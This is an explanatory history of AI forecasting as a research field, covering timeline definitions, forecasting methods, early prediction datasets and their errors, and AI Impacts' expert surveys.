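# How AI forecasting became a specialised research field

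## AI forecasting and the need it answered

AI forecasting is the study of how fast artificial intelligence will advance and what the effects will be. People in the field estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, how quickly the computing power and money devoted to those systems grow, and how much the systems will change the economy. Until about 2011 the subject was mostly a sideline. Computer scientists made predictions in interviews and futurists made them in books, but few people collected these predictions or assessed how good they were. Since then a small number of organisations, most of them non-profits and several based in Berkeley, California, have worked on the subject full-time.

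"AI forecasting" also has a newer meaning: forecasting done by AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* is about these systems, which now equal or beat the best humans at forecasting elections and other ordinary questions. Building them is a different line of work from forecasting AI, although some people do both.

The early demand for forecasts about AI came largely from two overlapping circles. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good. The rationalist community is the people around the website LessWrong, who practise explicit reasoning with probabilities. Many in both circles believed that very capable AI could bring about a global catastrophe, and whether to drop other causes for that one depended a good deal on when such AI would come. Governments became an audience later. When Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026),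 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the field for RAND, an American policy research organisation, they aimed three of their eight recommendations mainly at federal agencies, Congress and the national security community. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

### Dates, trends and economic effects

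An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People often give a single year in conversation, but a full forecast is a probability distribution over years, and the single year can be badly misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is known for expecting AI early, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median, the year by which he thought it as likely as not to have happened, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord thinks a smart policymaker who heard all this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when it would happen,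 and that this conclusion is a better summary than "four years".

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can do most or all human jobs at least as well as people, but the wording varies from survey to survey. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and her colleagues set a much stricter standard, asking about unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) tried to define HLMI more precisely, as AI that matches the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine could meet this definition and still be too expensive to replace any workers. For readers who cared about jobs,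 Muehlhauser suggested a different threshold of 70% of occupations, with twelve months of training and at human cost.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more popular term than transformative AI, but a vaguer one. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, while others use it for a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the funder Open Philanthropy, preferred a definition based on consequences. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI need not do most jobs or resemble a human mind. A system that only proposed hypotheses and designed experiments would count if it sped up science enough. His more detailed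 definition also includes an easier test, which AI meets if it can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that earned over half of the world's wages in 2016.

The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour. The HLMI question was about every task and the other about every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap seems hard to justify.

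Some forecasters track measurable quantities instead of predicting when AGI will arrive. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system. Training means repeatedly adjusting the system's internal numbers until it does well on examples. Forecasters also track the money spent and algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance. To track abilities, they can use estimates from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, of a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Forecasts of next year's training compute or time horizon have a great advantage over forecasts of AGI because everyone can soon see whether they were right.

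Economic forecasts are about growth, wages and employment. A common threshold is "explosive growth", which Karnofsky's 2021 essay *AI Timelines* defines as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, fast enough to double output in under three years. Unlike the other forecasts, these must also account for adoption, because firms may be slow to adopt a system that can already do the work.

### Asking people, extending trends, building models

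The most direct way to get a forecast is to ask people for one, whether by surveying AI scientists, opening a website where anyone may post probabilities, or recruiting people with good forecasting records. People can consider factors that nobody has measured. They can also answer without much thought, and in 2016 Karnofsky suspected that survey respondents had done so. He also worried that their predictions could be biased in either direction. People who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it, which would make their predicted dates too early. But scientists who project the past pace of research may overlook how many people have recently joined the field, which would make their predictions too late.

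The standard test of human forecasters is calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. Measuring calibration requires many questions with known answers, but the arrival of AGI is a single question that is still unresolved. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

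Short-range questions help somewhat. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, judged his own forecasts too slow as well. But the 18 months cover one fast trend, and anyone who guessed "fast" would have done well on most of the questions, so the comparison is closer to a single observation than to dozens.

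Extending a measured trend seems to take less judgment. The forecaster finds a quantity that grows at a steady rate and calculates when it will cross a threshold. An old version compared the power of affordable computers with estimates of how much computation the human brain does. Muehlhauser gave it little weight because those estimates differ by many orders of magnitude and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software was the real obstacle.

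A recent version uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) subtract one from that factor, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the curve to the point where the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. To use invented numbers, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. Three doublings bring it to 4, a fivefold speed-up, which takes a year and a half if the remainder doubles every six months and three years if it doubles every twelve.

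So the doubling time and the threshold both matter a great deal. The same forecasters had earlier used METR's time horizons, but they grew unhappy with that method partly because nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to manage to replace a programmer, or whether any finite length would be enough. The curve may also measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google, in which AI manages much shorter tasks on real work than the extended curves imply.

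In a model the forecaster writes down how several quantities combine to produce the result. A common design in this field compares a requirement with a budget. Let *R* be the training compute that some ability would need with today's methods. Let *S(t)* be the dollars a developer will spend on its largest training run in year *t*, *P(t)* the operations a dollar buys, and *A(t)* the gain from algorithmic progress since today. Then

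*C(t) = S(t) × P(t) × A(t)*

is the effective compute available in year *t*, and the forecast date is the first year in which *C(t)* is at least as large as *R*. Nobody knows *R*, so the forecaster puts a probability distribution on it and gets a distribution over years in return. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy is the best-known model of this type.

Other models use almost no detail about AI. In a 2023 review, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, separated "inside-view" models, which are based on how AI systems work, from "outside-view" models, which are based on general patterns such as how long people have been trying to develop AI. The inside-view models gave earlier dates. Cotra's had a median of 2052, whereas an outside-view model by Tom Davidson put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 20%, according to Karnofsky's summary.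 Two reports published by the same funder therefore disagreed about whether transformative AI was likely this century.

Forecasters now mix all these methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues compared five simple extrapolations with a larger model, then added their own judgment. They concluded that an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team would probably arrive in 2027. The separate methods gave similar dates, from February 2027 to mid-2028. However, the biggest single influence on the forecasters was one METR report, which estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and one of the extrapolations used figures that Anthropic had published about itself. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community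 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but put the probability of the 2027 date at under 50%.

### Ten years or a hundred

In the early 2010s, donors and young researchers needed to know roughly whether advanced AI was ten years away or a hundred. If it was a hundred, there was a stronger case for spending the money on disease and poverty, and people born decades later would be better placed to deal with AI. No university department or government office worked on the question full time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had thought about it most, but forecasting was only part of their work. As late as 2015, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial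 intelligence* (2015). The founders of AI Impacts took up the subject in 2014 after noticing how little research there was on it.

A small example shows why the date matters so much. Suppose a donor can pay for a research programme that bears fruit after 15 years, or for a project that delivers in two. If it finishes before advanced AI arrives, the programme does ten units of good; the short project does three. If AI comes in 10 years, the programme is worth little or nothing and the donor should fund the short project. If AI comes in 50, the programme is more than three times as good. A donor with a full timeline can do better than pick one of these cases, and multiply:

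*expected value = value if in time × probability that AI arrives after the work pays off*

If we ignore the small chance that AI arrives within two years, the programme is the better choice as long as the probability of AI within 15 years is below 70%.

Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its value. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, so a twelve-year project begun in 2026 would keep about half. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. However, direct work on AI safety may count for more today because few people do it now compared with the number who will later, and he grants that this consideration is sometimes the larger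 one.

The date also affects what kind of work is worth doing, as Ord's own earlier advice shows. In a 2014 piece for the Global Priorities Project, he took expert medians of 2040 and 2050 and concluded that there were roughly 25 to 35 years to go. With that much time, specific research might well go to the wrong problem, and he thought it quite plausible that doing it immediately had less than a tenth of the value of doing it later. Recruiting people and working out the right direction could be worth ten times as much. Career advice would change over the decades, from building the movement, to gathering money and influence, to specialist technical work. One reader replied that a movement needs some research to gather around, and that people learn things from doing research they would never learn from planning. Ord had allowed for some early research on similar grounds. But if the true date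 had been 2025, most of his schedule would have been useless.

However, a funder does not always need a median forecast. When Karnofsky made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016, he relied on the much weaker claim that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He also thought it quite plausible that the technology was more than 100 years away. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that 20 years is "urgent" for a philanthropist because grants that build a field take so long to pay off, and that the stakes more than made up for the low probability. Without the 10% forecast, he would have kept AI on his list of priorities but ranked it lower. Someone less willing to bet on unlikely, extreme outcomes could accept his forecast and still fund something else.

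Sarma and colleagues argue that being told an event has a 20% chance of happening is not much use to an official who wants to know whether a policy would change that figure. They want planners to treat early AGI like a war over Taiwan, as a contingency to prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. That is sensible for a defence ministry, which can prepare for several futures at once, but it helps less with choosing a single career. Grantmakers face a timing problem too. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because so few people are available to assess proposals, while transformative AI is approaching rapidly.

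As late as 2021 Karnofsky could write that no field of experts studied these questions. They touched on computer science, neuroscience, economics and history, and no discipline owned them. Nor did he want to leave them to the people who build AI, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but thought it would be a mistake to wait for a mature field before acting. It is still a small world. Mother Jones notes that Cotra, now at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts and now sits on OpenAI's board. The main groups, in order of founding, are these:

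| Year founded | Group | Founders | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | AI Impacts | Katja Grace, Paul Christiano | Surveys of AI researchers |
| 2014 | Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since 2025) | Holden Karnofsky, Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna | Biological anchors report |
| 2015 | Metaculus | Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin, Max Wainwright | Public forecasting website |
| 2017 | Stanford AI Index | Yoav Shoham and colleagues | Annual report on AI trends |
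| 2022 | Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla and six colleagues | Data on AI models and training compute |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Philip Tetlock, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues | Forecasting tournaments and expert panels |
| 2022 | METR (ARC Evals until 2023) | Beth Barnes | Time-horizon measurements |
| 2024 | AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | *AI 2027* scenario |

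## The first datasets of AI predictions, 2011–2014

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, needed a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive to make its case about the dangers of AI. Muehlhauser (2012), who ran the institute at the time, argued in a chapter with his colleague Anna Salamon that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow, and that it could destroy everything people value if nobody controlled it. Readers who thought human-level AI was centuries away had little reason to worry about the later steps in this argument.

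MIRI's first tool was a web application called The Uncertain Future, which Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They remarked that almost nobody had tried to tackle AI forecasting as a whole problem. The site's introduction, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, criticises most futurists for telling one specific story when they can't know which story is right. Users instead answered a series of questions by entering the full range of their uncertainty, and the program calculated what their answers implied about when human-level AI would arrive. Every number came from the user, so bad guesses produced a bad forecast.

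Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) collected 35 forms at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. The form described a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Sandberg and Bostrom warned against relying on these numbers because the sample was small and self-selected. On a separate question, the median respondent gave IBM's Watson computer a 64.5% chance of beating the champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which it did within weeks.

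### Ninety-five dated predictions

For MIRI's next project, Muehlhauser and the institute commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for published predictions about AI. They found 257, going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Kaj Sotala at MIRI sorted the predictions into categories, and Stuart Armstrong at FHI reduced each of the 95 to a single year.

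When Armstrong put the spreadsheet online, he explained in *AI timeline prediction data* how he had chosen a date for each prediction. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% probability, or the median expert's estimate for a panel. If someone had dated only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, he left the date uncorrected, since the list had about as many of one as of the other. Some cases required judgment, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range with a midpoint fifteen years away or simply thirty years. He invited readers to make their own estimates from a copy of the data that left his out. One entry was his own 2007 guess that AI would arrive in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by.

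In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) first asked whether experts should be expected to predict AI well. Psychologists had found that the quality of expert judgment depends mostly on the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they soon learn whether they were right, and when they can break the problem into parts. They do badly on one-off problems with no feedback, especially where they disagree. Predicting human-level AI has nearly all the bad features. Nobody has built such a machine before, and most experts get no feedback on their guesses. The only clearly favourable feature is that people expect some errors.

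They also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that yields to effort and money, such as making a video game, and people can estimate how long it will take, though often too optimistically. Insight means new ideas, which are harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since the nineteenth century. Predictions based on when computers will match the brain work only if AI needs no new insight, which the people who made them often didn't show.

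The data seemed to support the pessimism. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, compared with 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). A chart of the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much the same. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions. However, they did not find support for the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

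The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they look. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away, so the failed predictions were bound to have fairly short horizons. The cluster at 16 to 25 years is also modest, and Armstrong and Sotala themselves called it weak evidence of a preference among experts. A date that kept receding would count more against the forecasters. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later, cleaned version of the data, in which the predicted number of years until AI barely depended on when the prediction was made (the correlation was 0.13). If forecasters had had one fixed date in mind, that number should have fallen over time, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, which left little time for it to fall. Even if forecasters gave 16 to 25 years out of habit, they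 could still be right. Counted from 2012, that range is 2028 to 2037, and several of today's full-time forecasters give dates in or before it.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated these results and added five case studies. Two of them show how hard it can be to identify good forecasters in advance. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, thought that ten people could make a significant advance on problems like language and abstraction in one summer. They were leading computer scientists with plenty of practical experience, and they had broken the problem into parts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI when he attacked the field in 1965, comparing it to alchemy. Dreyfus was largely right and the Dartmouth group badly wrong, although Armstrong and colleagues admit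 that by all reasonable measures the reverse should have happened.

### The wrong column

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake that went unreported until 2016. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It had eight columns for how a person had arrived at a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" meant either that an expert had given a date from intuition or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought. That label was marked for 62 entries and not for the other 33, matching the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper. Sotala agreed that the label must have been mistaken for a record of who was an expert.

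One side of the comparison therefore held experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who deferred to experts. The other side held experts who gave reasons and most of the non-experts. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were on both sides because they had made predictions of each kind. These double entries made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but there were other oddities. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Grace found only about ten of the 95 entries obviously dubious and another 30 dubious for other reasons, so the column did overlap with real expertise, but she thought the overlap was too loose to support a conclusion about experts.

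Grace doesn't remember exactly how she noticed. She had been using the spreadsheet for other work at AI Impacts, and her best guess is that she wanted to see how cleaning the data would change the result and couldn't find the column she needed.

She had no time to redo the analysis with everyone properly classified, but Armstrong did a rough recount, which she added to her post. The recount separates AGI researchers, who aim to build general AI, from other AI researchers, most of whom work on narrower problems.

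| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still had a clear tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead. That overstates the pattern for the AI researchers, who put it more than 75 years away nearly as often. The groups were also very small. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which would make the 13% for "others" a single prediction.

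Sotala, in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed the mistake on a communication error. He was embarrassed by it but proud that he and Armstrong had shared their data, which let Grace catch it. He also argued that their overall conclusion survived, because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had still proved false, and the psychology of expertise still suggested that the task was very hard. His argument is mostly right. Wide disagreement means that many individual predictions must be wrong, although, as Grace had argued elsewhere, the overall spread of opinion may still be informative. The correction removes a reason for thinking that experts' dates are the same as everybody else's, but it doesn't show that their dates are more accurate.

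AI Impacts' cleaned dataset shows more clearly how the groups differ. It has 65 predictions instead of 95, mainly because Grace and her colleagues removed duplicates, survey results that the original treated as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date by which AI was more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers' earlier dates could reflect either knowledge or enthusiasm. The median was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though each of these two groups had only six people. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser later worked out that about 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel had interviewed.

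### Asking the experts directly

Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began interviewing experts about AI risk in 2011. According to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020), Kruel wanted dates for an AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts. Among those who gave a full set of numbers, the median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. However, the median was 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers, so the 2035 figure depends heavily on whom Kruel approached.

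Surveys correct for a bias towards early dates in public predictions. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public predictions by similar people and found that the surveys gave dates about a decade later, as one would expect if people who predict early dates are keener to publish them. The comparison is rough, since the survey dates ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later than the public predictions.

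In the most careful survey of the period, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the FHI philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They coined the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to avoid the associations of older terms, and defined it as the ability to do "most human professions". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

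| Group | Responses | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
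| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

About two-thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and the combined 50% date of 2040 matches the AGI group's. The most-cited authors are a better sample because nobody chose them for their interest in the subject. Muehlhauser thought the survey of this group was the only one up to 2015 without serious sampling faults. But only 29 of them replied, and their dates for a 50% chance varied widely, with a mean of 2072 and a standard deviation of 110 years.

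People who find the idea silly may not answer at all. Dreyfus, the sceptic who had been right in 1965, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To see whether such refusals mattered, Müller and Bostrom put extra pressure on 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied. Two then answered, and both expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median. That is slightly reassuring, but two people are too few to settle the question. About one respondent in six also answered "never" for the 90% date, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. Counting them would make the combined date later than 2075.

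Poll results can vary widely with the audience and the question. In an older poll, taken at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and allowed several choices. Cognitive science came top with 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40% and large datasets 36%, although today's most capable systems are neural networks trained on very large datasets. More worryingly, the choice of approach had no relevant correlation with the dates. If respondents had based their dates on how they expected HLMI to be built, those who chose different approaches should have given different dates. The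 surveys' definitions seem to have mattered just as little. The 2011 conference poll asked about a machine that could do virtually all cognitive work, and its median date for a 50% chance was 2050. The most-cited authors gave the same year for a machine that could do most jobs.

Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out what experts believed, and did not claim that the resulting predictions were well-founded. They argued that if experts thought superintelligence might well come within decades and could turn out badly, people should start studying the risks. The survey was good enough for that purpose, because it made it hard to maintain that only cranks expected human-level AI this century. It didn't help anyone choose between a project that would produce results in 10 years and one that would take 40, because there was no way to tell whose dates deserved more trust. The most-cited authors gave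 HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024. It did not arrive, but that doesn't show whether their forecasts were good, since events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten. Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence in 2015 and concluded that people knew very little about when HLMI would arrive, and that virtually no forecaster had explained their reasoning well enough for anyone else to find the source of a disagreement.

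### Measuring algorithms

Katja Grace studied how quickly existing software improves while she was a visiting fellow at MIRI, the year before she co-founded AI Impacts. MIRI saw this as one clue to how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence was a matter of software. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records for logic-puzzle solvers, game-playing programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Where the records mixed better algorithms with faster computers, she estimated the share due to hardware and credited the rest to software.

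Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, enough for a program to score roughly 57% against one from the year before. About half of that gain came from faster hardware. Better algorithms alone had roughly doubled the speed of programs for one kind of optimisation problem every year, while logic-puzzle solvers had improved by only 5–15% a year. Overall, algorithms accounted for between a third and a half of progress, and hardware for the rest. Improvement was usually fairly smooth from year to year, which counts somewhat against the idea that progress depends on rare insights, at least in areas where people already know what they are trying to improve.

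Grace warned that her figures were probably too high. People like to write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and the logic-puzzle solvers appeared to improve much faster in retrospective surveys than in competitions. She therefore put more trust in competitions and other records where someone had chosen the problems before knowing the results. Progress on what is easy to measure may also be faster than progress on what people care about.

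Grace's figures are easier to dispute than a median forecast of 2050, because a critic can check the chess ratings, pick different problems or question the share of progress due to hardware. They also filled a gap, since most people who extended trends to predict AI looked only at hardware, and Muehlhauser could name few other analyses of software trends. But the figures could not be used to predict a date for human-level AI without some estimate of how much progress it would take. They were least useful for machine learning, where gains in percentage accuracy seemed to be slowing. Grace cautioned that the apparent slowdown partly depended on the measure, because one more percentage point of accuracy may be worth much more to a translation program that is already 90% accurate than to one that is 30% accurate. AI Impacts later added a note that the figures stop in 2013 and that progress in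 machine learning had sped up since.

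## AI Impacts

AI Impacts began as an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano wrote out the case for different causes as structured arguments, with stated premises for each conclusion, and tried to improve them through rounds of discussion. In 2014 they narrowed the project to AI, a neglected subject that many decisions depended on, including their own. According to AI Impacts, they also saw plenty of projects worth doing there.

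They also gave up the structured arguments, because they found the format fragile. An argument built as a chain fails if one premise fails. They replaced them with a "knowledge web" of linked pages, each about one question or one body of evidence. A page on hardware prices, for example, is still useful to a reader who disagrees with the conclusion others draw from it. AI Impacts meant to keep revising the pages as people raised disagreements, and hoped that AI researchers, philanthropists and policymakers would read them.

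The organisation has always been small, and MIRI has housed it in Berkeley from early on. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced its first two grants. One was $8,700 from FHI to support the work until that September, and the other came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Open Philanthropy later gave money. In October 2023 AI Impacts listed four full-time staff, including its director, the physicist Rick Korzekwa. All four have since left, and Grace is now the only researcher, with two people in support roles.

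Christiano left much earlier. He went on to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR.

AI Impacts has also estimated how much computer hardware it would take to match the human brain. Grace, Korzekwa, Daniel Kokotajlo and others searched the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project.

### Four waves of a survey

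By mid-2015 AI Impacts had gathered every survey and dated prediction about human-level AI that it could find. The recent surveys agreed fairly well on a date between 2040 and 2050. But in *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) wrote that she didn't trust these dates much. She had looked for the reasoning behind them and found only a little, so she guessed that most were close to gut reactions. Also, some people took "human-level AI" to mean an almost perfect replica of a person, while others meant a program that could undercut human workers without resembling them. Her list of open questions began with what experts believe once someone has checked that they all mean the same thing.

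Her main attempt to find out is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which she has led four times. Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had come from conferences with a special interest in the subject. Grace and her colleagues instead wrote to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, whatever they worked on. They drew on NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023.

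Under AI Impacts' strict definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to think about what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

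Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. The jury exception and the feasibility point apply here too. The wording of both questions has hardly changed since 2016.

| Survey | Asked | Answered | Every task (HLMI), 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
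|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported the 2022 survey's forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059. A later paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported it as 2060. The 15% response rate for the 2023 survey excludes 1,607 email addresses that didn't work.

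AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026. The figures here come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers analysed responses from 1,580 people after removing those who should not have been invited. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 survey was larger.

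The expected wait for human-level AI had barely changed in the older predictions that MIRI collected, but in these surveys it fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Nearly all of the change in the expected date came after 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the expected HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Surveying more conferences doesn't seem to explain this, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to the rest.

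The same respondents changed their minds much less about the near future. Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of 18 tasks had become later. The averages are consistent with two explanations. Respondents may have come to expect faster progress between these tasks and HLMI, or their answers about HLMI may have partly followed the mood of 2023, while questions about specific tasks made them think about the tasks themselves.

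### From answers to one curve

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers turn these into a curve showing the chance that HLMI will have arrived by each future year.

They do this in two steps. First they fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves that start at zero today and rise towards 100%, with one number that sets the shape and another that sets the scale. The researchers choose the two numbers that make the squared differences between the curve and the person's three stated probabilities as small as possible. Then they average the curves. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that person *i*'s curve gives to HLMI by year *t*, and there are *n* people, the combined forecast is

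*F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n*

The published date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%, not the median of the respondents' own 50% dates. In 2023 the researchers also kept answers of "never", which Müller and Bostrom had left out, and entered them as 100 million years.

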